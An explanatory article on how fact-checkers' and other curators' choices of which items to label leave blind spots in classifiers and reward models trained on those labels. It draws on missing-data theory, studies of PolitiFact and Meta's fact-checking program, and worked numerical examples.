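# How editorial selection in human-labeled sources creates blind spots in learned evaluators

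## What is editorial selection, and why does it matter to a model that learns to judge?

A label is information that someone attaches to an item, such as "false" on a news claim, "malignant" on a scan, or "better" on one of two chatbot answers. Machine-learning models that judge things mostly learn from collections of labeled items, and with enough of them a model can guess the label of an item outside the collection. Editorial selection is the earlier decision about which items to label, and the person or organization that makes it is a curator.

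Fact-checking is a clear example of editorial selection. Fact-checkers investigate public statements and publish verdicts on them, but they have time for only a small share of what people say. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) point out that fact-checkers concentrate on claims that seem worth checking rather than a random sample. Three of the four work at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, so they are well placed to know. Selecting claims this way is sensible for a newsroom, but it becomes a problem when an engineer trains a model on the published verdicts and then uses it to judge all the claims that fact-checkers passed over.

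A learned evaluator is a model that judges items after training on human labels. The simplest kind is a classifier, which sorts items into categories such as "factual" and "misinformation". Another kind is a reward model, which is trained on human feedback to score answers. Typically, people compare pairs of answers to the same question, the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers then use its scores to train another model, such as a chatbot. The curator of a reward model's training data is whoever picked the questions and the candidate answers.

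Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges by asking them for ratings. Such a judge may never have trained on a dataset of verdicts, but its ratings still depend on what its training covered. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, in the role of various American adults, to rate the believability of claims about events after its training data ended. On a scale of 1 to 7, true claims scored 1.27 points above false ones where the model reported general knowledge of the topic, but only 0.28 points above where it reported no factual basis. The training cutoff caused this gap in knowledge, not editorial selection, but gaps left by editorial selection would be expected to affect a judge in a similar way.

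### From a claim to a test set

Suppose a man posts in an online neighborhood group that the local water company has quietly doubled its fluoride dose. A classifier can learn from this claim only if the claim makes it through many stages of selection.

A fact-checker first has to notice a claim. Full Fact uses software to help monitor news media, politics and social media, and Facebook users can flag posts, but a post in a small group may still go unnoticed. An editor then has to judge the claim check-worthy, meaning that it merits a fact-check, which is a separate question from whether it is true. Editors give a lot of weight to reach and possible harm, and a post with forty readers has little of either.

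Say the editor takes it on anyway. The investigation may end without a firm answer, or may show that the man was right. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that fact-checkers drop some investigations that prove inconclusive or turn up no misinformation, so even a claim that a fact-checker chose and examined may never get a public label.

Fact-checkers often tag their published articles in a standard format, ClaimReview, which search engines and researchers can read automatically. Guo and colleagues gathered 251,326 distinct claims this way, and fact-checkers had rated more than three quarters of the reviewed claims false or misleading. Few people would consider even an archive this large representative of everything that people assert.

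Dataset builders then select again. In *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification*, Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues (2023) give an insider account of a project that assembled about 13,000 claims from 115 fact-checking organizations. The team excluded claims with inconclusive verdicts and claims on which fact-checkers disagreed. About 95% of the remaining claims were labeled "misinformation". *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) starts from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, and removes claims that do not come from public figures because PolitiFact had rated most of these social media posts as fake. The remaining 17,856 claims could not include the fluoride post, however PolitiFact had rated it. *FACTors* (2025) finds that most fact-checking datasets cover a particular period and draw on only a few of the available fact-checking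 sources.

Finally, the developers train the classifier on one part of the dataset and hold back the rest as a test set, to measure how often it correctly labels claims it wasn't trained on. A platform may then run the classifier on every post its users write, including the one about fluoride.

### Wrong labels, biased labels and missing labels

People who complain about "bad data" in this area can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

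A wrong label is an error about a particular item, which can occur because an annotator misreads a claim or because the evidence changes after the verdict. For most of 2020, Western media widely dismissed the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. PolitiFact later removed its original assessment of the claim from its database and called it "widely disputed". A classifier trained on an older copy of the database would have learned the original verdict.

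When labels are biased, their errors on some kind of item lean in one direction. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) argues that cognitive biases are inherent in human judgments and so pass into the datasets that researchers use to train fact-checking models. Dataset builders can also introduce bias. The project that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe had only two categories for conclusive verdicts and put every "half true" claim under misinformation, so the labels for these claims all leaned in the same direction.

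Editorial selection harms a dataset by leaving labels missing, either because nobody made them or because nobody outside the newsroom can see them. A dataset can lack labels for whole kinds of claims even when every label it has is correct and fair.

Rechecking a dataset by hand will catch many wrong labels. Biased labels are harder to catch because a pattern in the data may reflect either a bias or a real difference. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls such biases fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data. Rechecking does not help with missing labels, and neither does collecting more verdicts from the same desk if it keeps choosing claims in the same way. Missing labels can also be mistaken for biased ones. If fair judges mostly pick suspicious claims and seldom publish the ones that turn out to be true, they can produce an archive in which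 95% of claims are misinformation, which makes them look harsh.

### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

An evaluator's target population is every item it will have to judge in use, labeled or not. For a platform's misinformation classifier, that might be every factual claim users post. The test set is much narrower because, like the training set, it excludes the claims that fact-checkers left out. As Domínguez Hernández and colleagues put it, 100% accuracy on the test set would mean only that the model predicts all the labels fact-checkers gave to claims it had not trained on.

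A high test score can guarantee little about accuracy on unchecked claims. Suppose fact-checkers label one claim in a hundred, and a classifier gets 95% of the labeled claims held back for testing right. Its accuracy over all claims could be anything from about 1% to just under 100%. The extremes are unlikely, but ruling them out requires either labels for some of the unchecked claims or an assumption about them. Even a useless classifier that always answers "misinformation" would score 95% on a test set like the one above, where 95% of the claims are misinformation, but only 10% on a platform where one claim in ten is.

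The project's data scientists knew about the second problem and reported separate scores for the two categories. They also split the data by event, so that the test claims concerned events that did not appear in training. This made the test much harder and its scores more trustworthy. But fact-checkers had still chosen to cover every one of those events.

A blind spot is a part of the target population where labels are absent or unrepresentative, so the evaluator makes errors there that the usual test set does not show. For example, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on electrocardiograms from patients whose doctors had sent them for cardiac catheterization, an invasive test. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is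 chance. Among catheterized patients, the models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 at predicting who would need a stent or bypass. Among patients who were not catheterized, they scored between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than chance, at predicting serious cardiac events within 30 days.

The two outcomes differ because nobody knows the state of an untested patient's arteries. That difference may explain some of the drop, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since a model trained on a type of heart attack that shows clearly on the electrocardiogram scored 0.693 on the same cardiac events in the same untested patients.

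Developers often build a system on one population and use it on another, even when no curator is involved. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that many practitioners therefore cannot rely on the performance figures vendors supply. Editorial selection is a special case in which the populations differ because of someone's deliberate choice, so we can ask how that choice worked.

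### How labels go missing

Statisticians' vocabulary for this question goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which examined when an analyst may safely ignore the process that caused some data to be missing. The useful quantity is the selection probability, or propensity, which is the chance that an item with given properties is chosen for labeling.

Labels are missing completely at random when every item has the same probability of being selected for labeling. This would happen if a fact-checking desk kept a full list of claims and chose which ones to check by lottery. The labeled claims would be representative of the full list, so the only loss would be having less data.

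Labels are missing at random when, among items with the same recorded properties, the chance of being labeled does not depend on what the label would be. The name is misleading, because the choice of what to label may be far from random. For example, a fact-checking desk might check most statements by government ministers and very few by bloggers, record who made each one, and choose within each group without regard to truth. Ministers' statements will make up most of the archive, but the few claims by bloggers that were checked will still resemble those that were not, so an analyst can learn about bloggers from them.

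Labels are "missing not at random" when whether an item was labeled depends on the unseen label, or on something unrecorded that is related to it. For example, fact-checkers drop some investigations because they found nothing false, so those findings go unpublished. An editor's hunch, which the dataset doesn't record, can have the same effect. PolitiFact's criteria for choosing claims include whether a claim is potentially misleading. If editors can sense this with any accuracy, the claims they choose will be false more often than similar-looking claims they skip.

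What the dataset records therefore matters as much as how the curator chose the claims. If a desk picks claims by how widely people have shared them, and false claims spread further, then an analyst who has the share counts can treat the labels as missing at random. If the dataset's builders delete the share counts, the same labels become missing not at random. An analyst cannot tell which situation holds from the labeled claims alone, and needs either to know how the desk works or to have verdicts on some of the claims it skipped.

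A further condition, overlap, holds when every kind of item in the target population has some chance of being labeled. The PolitiFact dataset without social media posts fails this condition. The posts were left out because of who made the claim, which is recorded, so the labels could count as missing at random. But a model can't learn from ordinary users' posts because the dataset contains none.

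*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a plain-language introduction, credits Rubin's 1976 paper with all three classes. But Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, found no mention of "missing completely at random" in that paper. They also found that later authors often cite Rubin for a stricter condition than his. His definition concerns only the pattern of gaps that occurred, while most later ones cover every pattern that could have occurred.

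### Wages, biopsies and bail

Economists encountered this problem when studying wages. They can observe wages only for people who have jobs, and people who could expect low pay have more reason not to work, so the recorded wages come from an unrepresentative group. Heckman, in *Sample selection bias as a specification error* (1979, reprinted in 2013), treated the resulting bias as a case of leaving a relevant variable out of an equation. He proposed estimating who gets into the sample, then using that estimate to supply the omitted variable.

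In medicine, the problem is called verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which settles the diagnosis, only to men whose PSA is above some threshold, so they learn little about cancer in men below it.

In another example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 men have cancer. The blood test flags 60 of them and 180 of the 900 healthy men, so it catches 60% of cancers and clears 80% of healthy men. Doctors then biopsy every man the test flagged and one in ten of the rest. They find 64 cancers, 60 of them flagged, and conclude that the test catches 94%. They also biopsy 252 healthy men, of whom the test had cleared only 72, so it appears to clear just 29%. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the general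 pattern, in which leaving out unverified patients makes a test look better at finding disease and worse at clearing the healthy. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction that works when the decision to biopsy depended only on recorded facts such as the test result, meaning that the diagnoses are missing at random.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem selective labels, where an earlier human decision determines which outcomes or labels anyone observes. Schubert and colleagues trace the formal version to a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and others. Bail is a standard example, since a court can see whether a defendant commits a crime while awaiting trial only if a judge released that defendant. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) attributes the core difficulty to evaluation data that come from the same decision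 system people want to improve.

Missing information is easier to recover in fact-checking than in court. A claim that fact-checkers skipped last year usually still exists, and somebody who investigates it can often find out whether it was true. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

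## How do fact-checkers choose claims, and what do they leave out?

Fact-checking desks are fairly open about how they choose claims. Full Fact (2025) says its staff monitor senior politicians' morning broadcast interviews while colleagues take turns searching newspapers, websites and social media. Software helps them find repeats of claims they have already checked. They choose which claims to take on by weighing about a dozen considerations, including how prominent a claim is, how often people repeat it, how much harm it could do, whether it is going viral, and whether they can check it under their partnership with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

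Other desks work in a similar way. *The truth game* (Cazzamatta, 2025) drew on 40 interviews with fact-checkers and 3,154 debunking articles published in 2022 by more than 20 organizations in eight countries. Desks first required a claim to be checkable (evidence could in principle settle it), verifiable (the desk had enough data and resources to settle it), and widespread enough that a fact-check would not simply give it publicity. They then considered factors such as timeliness and the speaker's prominence.

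For *What makes a claim checkworthy?*, Nenno (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers in Germany and Austria, then collected 4,959 fact-checks from four organizations and the 9,189 claims these articles linked to. Published fact-checks don't show which claims fact-checkers rejected, so the evidence about those claims comes mainly from what fact-checkers said in the interviews.

### What each criterion removes

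Fact-checkers need claims they can check, so they leave out opinions, predictions, and statements too vague to test. Full Fact notes that an opinion can look like a factual claim. Social media posts often mix the two, so a classifier that scores every post will score a lot of material that no fact-checker would have rated.

Fact-checkers leave out both true and false claims when the evidence is out of reach, as with an account of a private meeting or a rumor about an explosion an hour ago. Their archives therefore contain mostly claims that somebody could resolve with the evidence available.

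The virality condition removes claims with small audiences, like the fluoride post in the neighborhood group, and claims that have just begun to spread. It also favors claims whose reach is easy to measure. Nenno found that desks checked much of the content from alternative media only if people had also shared it on social media, where likes and shares give an estimate of its audience. A claim that reached as many people through a newsletter or podcast would have no such estimate. The fact-checkers Nenno interviewed also wrote mainly for people who were unsettled by misinformation but had not yet joined a conspiracy circle, which is a reason to skip claims that circulate only among committed believers.

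When fact-checkers choose claims by the speaker's prominence, they tend to leave out claims by obscure people. Full Fact says it is more likely to cover an incorrect claim by the Prime Minister on national radio than one by a councillor on local radio. Cazzamatta found that independent organizations and the fact-checking desks of established media gave more weight to a source's prominence than global news agencies did.

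Fact-checking favors repeated claims over one-off claims. Well over 50 times, Full Fact has seen people confuse the number of patients on National Health Service waiting lists with the number of cases. Its staff can deal with each repeat quickly because they have already done the research, whereas a new claim needs research from scratch.

Harm is harder to judge than reach. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) sets out a procedure for assessing harm that fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying since 2024. They ask whether a claim would leave believers with a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause a particular harm, and whether those people are able and motivated to act on it. The number of believers needed depends on the harm. A single gunman attacked the Washington pizza restaurant that conspiracy theorists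 had linked to child abuse, while a damaging consumer boycott takes thousands of people.

Fact-checkers who followed this procedure strictly would skip a news report that gave the wrong model of a crashed plane, as well as most false claims that hardly anyone believes. The procedure also reflects their earlier choices about what to check, because Cunliffe-Jones developed it from 250 claims that fact-checkers had already identified as inaccurate or misleading.

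Full Fact also considers how wrong or misleading a claim is, and describes its task as choosing among the incorrect claims it sees. It is therefore unlikely to choose true claims unless they look false at first.

A dataset can record a claim's reach, but Nenno found that fact-checking desks judge less measurable qualities, such as whether a claim matters to people personally, by discussing them in team meetings. Those discussions, like an editor's hunches, go unrecorded, so they can leave labels missing not at random.

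### The rules that came with Meta's money

In 2016 Meta launched a program that paid outside organizations to rate content on its platforms. As PolitiFact explained in January 2025, Meta showed its partners posts that might need checking, and they chose among them by their own editorial standards. The program focused on claims that evidence showed were clearly misleading or false, so partners had little reason to spend time on ambiguous ones.

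It also exempted politicians. Gonzalez, Mota and Stremlau (2026), in *“When politicians make claims, we are journalists”*, report that partners may not rate claims by candidates, office holders, political parties or party leaders. They interviewed 20 fact-checkers in ten European Union countries, many of whom objected to the rule. One pointed out that users with a small reach get fact-checked while a politician can spread disinformation without sanction from the platform. Partners may still check politicians on their own websites, and the interviewees said they did.

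The program nevertheless led fact-checking desks to focus on rumors. Cazzamatta (2025), in *Fact-Checkers as New Journalistic Mediators*, studied the verification units of global news agencies and found that at least 90% of their fact-checks concerned online rumors, except at the German agency dpa. Virality on Meta's platforms was one of the units' main criteria for choosing claims.

Two datasets that researchers could fairly call fact-checking datasets can therefore cover different speakers. One built from ratings under Meta's program would contain almost no statements by politicians, while the PolitiFact dataset described earlier, which excluded social media posts, contained only statements by public figures.

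### Which members of Congress get checked

Researchers usually can't list everyone whom fact-checkers ignored, but they can for Congress because its membership is public. In *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024) counted how often PolitiFact checked each member of Congress each year from 2018 to 2021, including members it never checked.

Members of Congress received an average of 0.38 checks each per year, or roughly 820 in all over four years. Most members received none. The most-checked 20% received 90% of the checks, leaving about 80 for everyone else. Bernie Sanders received more than all the members from 22 states combined. PolitiFact checked nobody from Arkansas, Nebraska, South Dakota or Wyoming. Members from West Virginia, Wisconsin and Vermont received 23% of the checks, though these states together have 2.5% of the US population.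 Sanders represents Vermont, and PolitiFact had state offices in the other two.

Greene and colleagues then used regression to estimate how the number of checks varied with each characteristic when others were held fixed. They accounted for how often the Associated Press mentioned a member, the member's Facebook followers and posts, how toxic those posts were, how often they linked to low-quality news sites, and years in Congress. Leaders, who included members who had run for president in 2016 or 2020 as well as those with formal leadership posts, received about 1.9 more checks a year than other members (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 2.9). Members whom the Associated Press mentioned more often also received more checks.

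Party made no significant difference. Republicans received an estimated 0.03 more checks a year than comparable Democrats, with a confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.16 more. The result held when the team changed the regression's form and the definition of a leader. But 0.16 is sizable relative to the average of 0.38, so the data do not rule out a moderate imbalance.

Greene and colleagues conclude that PolitiFact's way of selecting claims is unlikely to create partisan bias in measures built from its fact-checks. However, their data record only the number of fact-checks.

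The study did not examine which statements PolitiFact chose from each member. Fact-checkers could check both parties equally often while picking the wildest statements from one and fairly ordinary ones from the other. The study is more cautious about prominence, warning that a tool built on PolitiFact's data may do badly on claims by less prominent members if those members make different kinds of claims.

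### Do fact-checkers favor a party?

Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025), in *Why Us and not Them?*, reach a less reassuring conclusion from PolitiFact's earlier fact-checks. Between January 2009 and January 2013, PolitiFact checked about 2,200 claims by Republicans and about 1,200 by Democrats. It rated 69% of the Republican claims and 56% of the Democratic ones false, if "half true" counts as false. Republicans may have said more false things, or PolitiFact may have sought out their false claims. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois use game theory to ask which motives could produce both imbalances.

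In the model, two politicians, L and R, compete for votes on an issue. At least one of them has a true fact to offer. A politician who lacks one can admit it or make something up. If both present a fact, the fact-checker picks one of them to check. A politician caught making something up loses the election and also suffers a "shame cost", which stands for lasting damage to her reputation.

Suppose the fact-checker only wants to catch falsehoods and doesn't care whose they are. If R's claims were more likely to be false, the fact-checker would always check R. R would then stop making things up, L could do so freely, and the fact-checker would do better by switching to L. The situation is stable only when both politicians' claims are equally likely to be false. In symbols, this requires

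p_r × f_l = p_l × f_r

where p_r is the probability that only R has a true fact, p_l is the probability that only L has one, and f_l and f_r are the probabilities that L and R make something up when they lack one. For example, say L lacks a true fact on 30% of issues and R on 40%. If L always makes something up in that situation, R must do so three quarters of the time, so that each presents a false fact on 30% of issues.

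An impartial fact-checker in this model may still check R more often, because R has more occasions to lie and a low shame cost does little to deter her. But among the claims it checks, the share that are false should be the same for both politicians. PolitiFact's shares were 69% and 56%, so Andreottola and Louis-Sidois conclude that it was not seeking falsehoods impartially.

They find two kinds of bias that could fit the numbers. The first is a strong bias in favor of Democrats, in which the fact-checker gains from exposing Republican falsehoods and confirming Democratic truths. The second is a mild bias against Democrats, in which the fact-checker wants to catch falsehoods from both parties but values catching Democrats more. Democrats respond by being more careful, so fewer of their claims are false. This second explanation also requires that Republicans lack a true fact more often. Both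 explanations require a low shame cost.

The model's assumptions make it weak evidence of bias. It assumes that politicians adjust their honesty to the risk of being checked, yet most members of Congress in the later study went four years without a check. It also assumes that fact-checkers don't pick more doubtful claims from one side than from the other, or withhold some results. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois defend this by saying that such behavior would violate fact-checkers' guidelines. But looking for doubtful claims is a normal part of the job, and fact-checkers drop some investigations when they find nothing false.

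Averages can mislead here too. A fact-checking desk that wants to catch falsehoods has to decide which claim to check next. The next Republican claim and the next Democratic claim might look equally doubtful, even if one party's already-checked claims include more blatant falsehoods. The share of checked claims rated false would then differ between the parties without any bias.

Pressure to appear balanced could have a similar effect. For *The WEIRD governance of fact-checking and the politics of content moderation*, Vinhas and Bastos (2023) interviewed 37 experts from 27 countries and found that fact-checkers have to balance the number of checks on each political side. PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, has also said it aims for balance. If one party makes fewer doubtful claims, fact-checkers who want similar numbers from both will have to check some of that party's more ordinary statements,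 which are more likely to be true.

The two studies of PolitiFact are compatible because they measure different things. Greene and colleagues covered only members of Congress, while the earlier data include anyone an OpenAI model could link to a party, such as governors and presidential candidates. The studies also cover different periods. Republicans held a contested presidential primary in 2011 and 2012 and Democrats did not, which would have raised the Republican count even if PolitiFact ignored party when choosing claims. Greene and colleagues also adjusted for prominence and the quality of what members shared, whereas the figures of 2,200 and 1,200 are raw totals. Neither study measures how often each party's unchecked claims were false, because that would require verdicts on claims PolitiFact skipped.

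### Different choices, similar verdicts

Two fact-checking organizations that seldom check the same claims will have different archives even when their judgments agree. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, compared 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes, an American site that investigates rumors, with 10,710 from PolitiFact, all published between January 2016 and August 2022. An automated search for articles about the same claim found a PolitiFact match for only 749 of the Snopes claims, or 6.4%.

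Snopes and PolitiFact gave identical ratings to 521 of the 749 matched claims, about 70%. Lee and colleagues read the other 228 by hand. In 98 cases the ratings differed because the rating scales did. Snopes has categories such as "scam" and "satire" that PolitiFact lacks. In 59 the fact-checkers focused on different aspects of a claim. For example, both found that members of Congress had not raised their own pay by 21%, but PolitiFact rated the claim "mostly false" rather than "false" because their office budgets had gone up. In another 57 the claims were similar but not the same. After allowing for such differences, the team found one real contradiction.

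Smaller studies, which Lee and colleagues summarize, found more disagreement. Lim (2018) compared how PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker handled statements by presidential candidates in 2016. Only 10% of the statements were checked by both. On those, they agreed about obvious truths and falsehoods but less often about statements in between. Marietta and colleagues (2015) compared three fact-checkers on three contested subjects. They agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Only PolitiFact had assessed claims about the influence of racism.

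These agreement rates describe only claims that two desks both chose, and such claims may be easier to settle than most. Even so, these archives appear to differ much more in their choice of claims than in their verdicts. That choice can also change the mix of labels. Lee and colleagues found that Snopes rated a claim true or mostly true in 28.7% of its fact-checks, compared with 11.0% for PolitiFact. Since the two rarely contradict each other, the most likely reason is that a larger share of the claims Snopes checks turn out to be true.

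Because fact-checkers' archives overlap little, combining them adds many new claims. But the combined archive still lacks the kinds of claims that every fact-checking desk avoids, such as those with tiny audiences or no accessible evidence.

### What changed after Meta left

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States. The program continued elsewhere, but the announcement still mattered well beyond the country. Nearly 160 projects were taking part early that year, about a third of the world's active fact-checking projects, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025).

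The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organizations in 71 countries. On average, Meta's program supplied 34.3% of their revenue in 2025, down from 45.5% the year before, and the share from TikTok's program fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. More than a third of the organizations cut staff.

Coverage narrowed at the same time. The share of organizations that checked any claims about climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5%, and the share that checked historical claims fell from 59.9% to 40.1%. The shares for public health and elections fell by less than ten points each, and those for every other listed topic fell too. The share of organizations that focused mostly on political content rose from 11% to 19%. This would make sense if organizations were depending less on a program that exempted politicians, but the survey can't establish the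 cause. The network says it is unclear whether organizations ran short of resources or narrowed their scope on purpose. The figures count organizations rather than articles, so they don't show how many climate claims went unchecked.

Some sources of verdicts have disappeared. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counts more than 30 fact-checking projects that stopped in 2025 and 10 that started, leaving 437 active in June 2026. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, and Logically Facts closed after losing its revenue from Meta and TikTok. A dataset that spans these years will show shifts in topic and source caused by budgets rather than by changes in what people were saying.

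In the United States, Meta now relies on Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts. These users choose differently from professional fact-checkers. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 and found that only 3.0% carried a note. The equivalent figure for X, whose notes system has run longer, was 20.5%. Meta says it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under its old US fact-checking program. Meta's claim and the 3.0% figure can both be right if users mostly write notes on posts that AFP never checked, but a comparison with one bureau can't show how users' choices differ from those of other fact-checkers.

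On September 9, 2026, Meta said it had begun testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step toward replacing professional fact-checking there, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Meta gave no date for the switch. Its oversight board, which the company funds, objected that notes often rely on fact-checks. If so, fewer professional fact-checks would also leave note writers with less to cite.

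### Accurate stories that mislead

A fact-checking program can also miss content because of what it counts as misinformation. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024), Allen, Watts and Rand studied 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines shared on Facebook in early 2021. In experiments with 18,725 participants, they measured how vaccine-related headlines changed intentions to get vaccinated. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict each link's effect, and combined these predictions with the number of people who had seen each link.

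Misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged did more damage per view than unflagged content that encouraged skepticism about vaccines, but few people saw it. The unflagged content reached far more people, and its estimated total effect was 46 times as large. Stories about rare deaths after vaccination were among the most viewed. One, from the Chicago Tribune, reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after being vaccinated and that health officials were investigating.

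The 46-fold gap does not measure how much fact-checkers overlooked. Meta reduces the distribution of posts that its partners rate false, so flagged content may have had a small audience partly because it was fact-checked. The total effects are also predictions about intentions, not counts of people who went unvaccinated.

More importantly, much of the unflagged content was accurate. In the Tribune story, the doctor had died and officials were investigating. Fact-checkers who left the story alone were applying their definition of misinformation correctly, so the gap comes partly from that definition. A classifier that learned from their verdicts and passed the story as true would be right if it were meant to find false claims, but it would miss one of the most widely seen examples on Facebook if it were meant to find content that misleads people about vaccines.

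## When does selective labeling bias an evaluator, and when is it harmless?

Some of these habits do little harm to a model that learns from the verdicts. If a desk checks a hundred claims by ministers for every one by a blogger, the model can still learn accurately how often each group is wrong. Other habits, such as dropping claims that turn out to be true, mislead a model however many verdicts it trains on. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information, explains the difference.

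### The ratio that matters

Let x stand for everything a dataset records about a claim, such as its wording, topic and speaker. A platform wants to know P(false | x), the probability that a claim with those properties is false. A model trained on fact-checks instead learns P(false | x, checked), the share of false claims among those with properties x that fact-checkers labeled. By Bayes' rule,

P(false | x, checked) = P(false | x) × P(checked | false, x) / P(checked | x)

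The same equation holds with "true" in place of "false". Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(checked | x) and leaves

odds(false | x, checked) = odds(false | x) × P(checked | false, x) / P(checked | true, x)

The odds are the probability that a claim is false divided by the probability that it is true, so a 10% chance of being false means odds of 1 to 9. The left side is what the model learns, and the first term on the right is what it should learn. The last ratio is the chance that a false claim with properties x gets a label, divided by the chance that a true claim with the same properties gets one. "Checked" here means that a verdict reached the dataset, so a claim counts as unchecked if fact-checkers investigated it but dropped the investigation.

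If the ratio is 1, selection does not distort the learned probability at x. If it is 3, the model learns odds three times too high. The overall chance of being checked doesn't appear in the formula, so a desk can rarely check bloggers without biasing the model's estimates for them.

An invented example shows how much the ratio can matter. Suppose prominent speakers make 2,000 claims in a month, obscure speakers make 8,000, and 10% of each group's claims are false. Fact-checkers examine 60% of the prominent speakers' false claims and 5% of their true ones, but only 1% of the obscure speakers' false claims and none of their true ones.

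| Speakers | All claims | False among all claims | Checked, false | Checked, true | False among checked claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 2,000 | 10% | 120 | 90 | 57% |
| Obscure | 8,000 | 10% | 8 | 0 | 100% |

For prominent speakers the ratio is 60% divided by 5%, or 12. Multiplying the true odds of 1 to 9 by 12 gives 12 to 9, or the 57% in the table. For obscure speakers the ratio has no finite value because its denominator is zero.

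A model trained on these labels learns to treat a speaker's obscurity as evidence that a claim is false, although in this invented world fame has no bearing on truth. More data would make this wrong lesson look more certain. Eight examples from one month don't support much of a conclusion, but after a hundred such months the archive would contain 800 false claims by obscure speakers and still no true ones.

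### Choosing by speaker alone

Now suppose the fact-checkers had chosen claims without regard to truth, labeling 60% of prominent speakers' claims and 1% of obscure speakers' claims. They would have 1,200 labels for prominent speakers and 80 for obscure ones, with about 10% false in each group. A model could learn the right rate for both. The estimate for obscure speakers would be rougher, with a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points instead of 0.9, but more labels would reduce that error.

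Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, analyzed this kind of selection for several common types of classifier. If selection depends only on the model's inputs, and every kind of item has some chance of selection, then a method that estimates P(false | x) directly, such as logistic regression, gives the same answer with enough data as it would from a random sample. The inputs have to include everything that affects selection, even properties that don't directly affect the label.

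This argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to be right about every kind of claim at once. Suppose politicians' statements that cite a study are usually true, while health rumors that cite a study are usually false. A model that has to give "cites a study" a single weight can't fit both. If most of the labels are for politicians' statements, training will produce a weight that fits them, and the model will rate rumors as more credible when they cite a study. This happens even if fact-checkers ignored truth when choosing claims and labeled thousands of rumors.

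*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces the general point to work by Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000. Maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting a model, finds the version that best matches the training data. If no version is exactly right, this one can be very different from the best match for the target population. If some version is exactly right, maximum likelihood finds it without correction. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of such problems, maximum likelihood on the selected data also achieves the best error rate any method could guarantee.

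Zadrozny tested several methods on the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records, by making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set. She measured errors on an unselected test set. For logistic regression, the gap in errors between biased and unbiased training narrowed as the training sets grew. Naive Bayes, which assumes the inputs are unrelated once the label is known, made more errors as the biased training set grew. A decision tree did very well, although her analysis had suggested selection would affect it.

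Zadrozny had sorted methods into those that selection on the inputs affects and those that it doesn't. Fan, Davidson and colleagues, including Zadrozny, later revised this view in *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*. They argue that the same method can be sensitive to selection on one dataset and insensitive on another, depending on whether it can represent the true pattern there. Developers seldom know the true pattern, so they can't establish that selection is harmless just by choosing logistic regression. Large neural networks can represent many more patterns, but *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* notes that highly flexible models can be misspecified too.

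### Claims with no chance of a label

The PolitiFact dataset that excluded social media posts contains no claims by ordinary users. For those claims, both selection probabilities in the odds formula are zero, so their ratio is undefined. A model trained on the dataset will still score the fluoride post, but only by extending patterns from public figures' statements to a neighborhood group.

Such an extrapolation can be correct. If the chance that a claim is false follows a simple curve whose general form we know, labels from one stretch of the curve can determine the rest. But we can't confirm from labels for public figures that the curve continues the same way for everyone else. Two models could make the same predictions for every politician in the dataset and different predictions for every neighborhood post, and they would get identical scores on the usual test set.

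This problem is hard to avoid when experts choose which cases get labeled. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that the cases experts find easiest may never get a label. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so a model of how released defendants behave may have no such cases to learn from. Fact-checking leaves out easy cases of the opposite kind, because editors don't assign reporters to check claims that everybody knows are true, such as that Christmas falls on December 25. A model trained on fact-checks may therefore encounter very few such claims.

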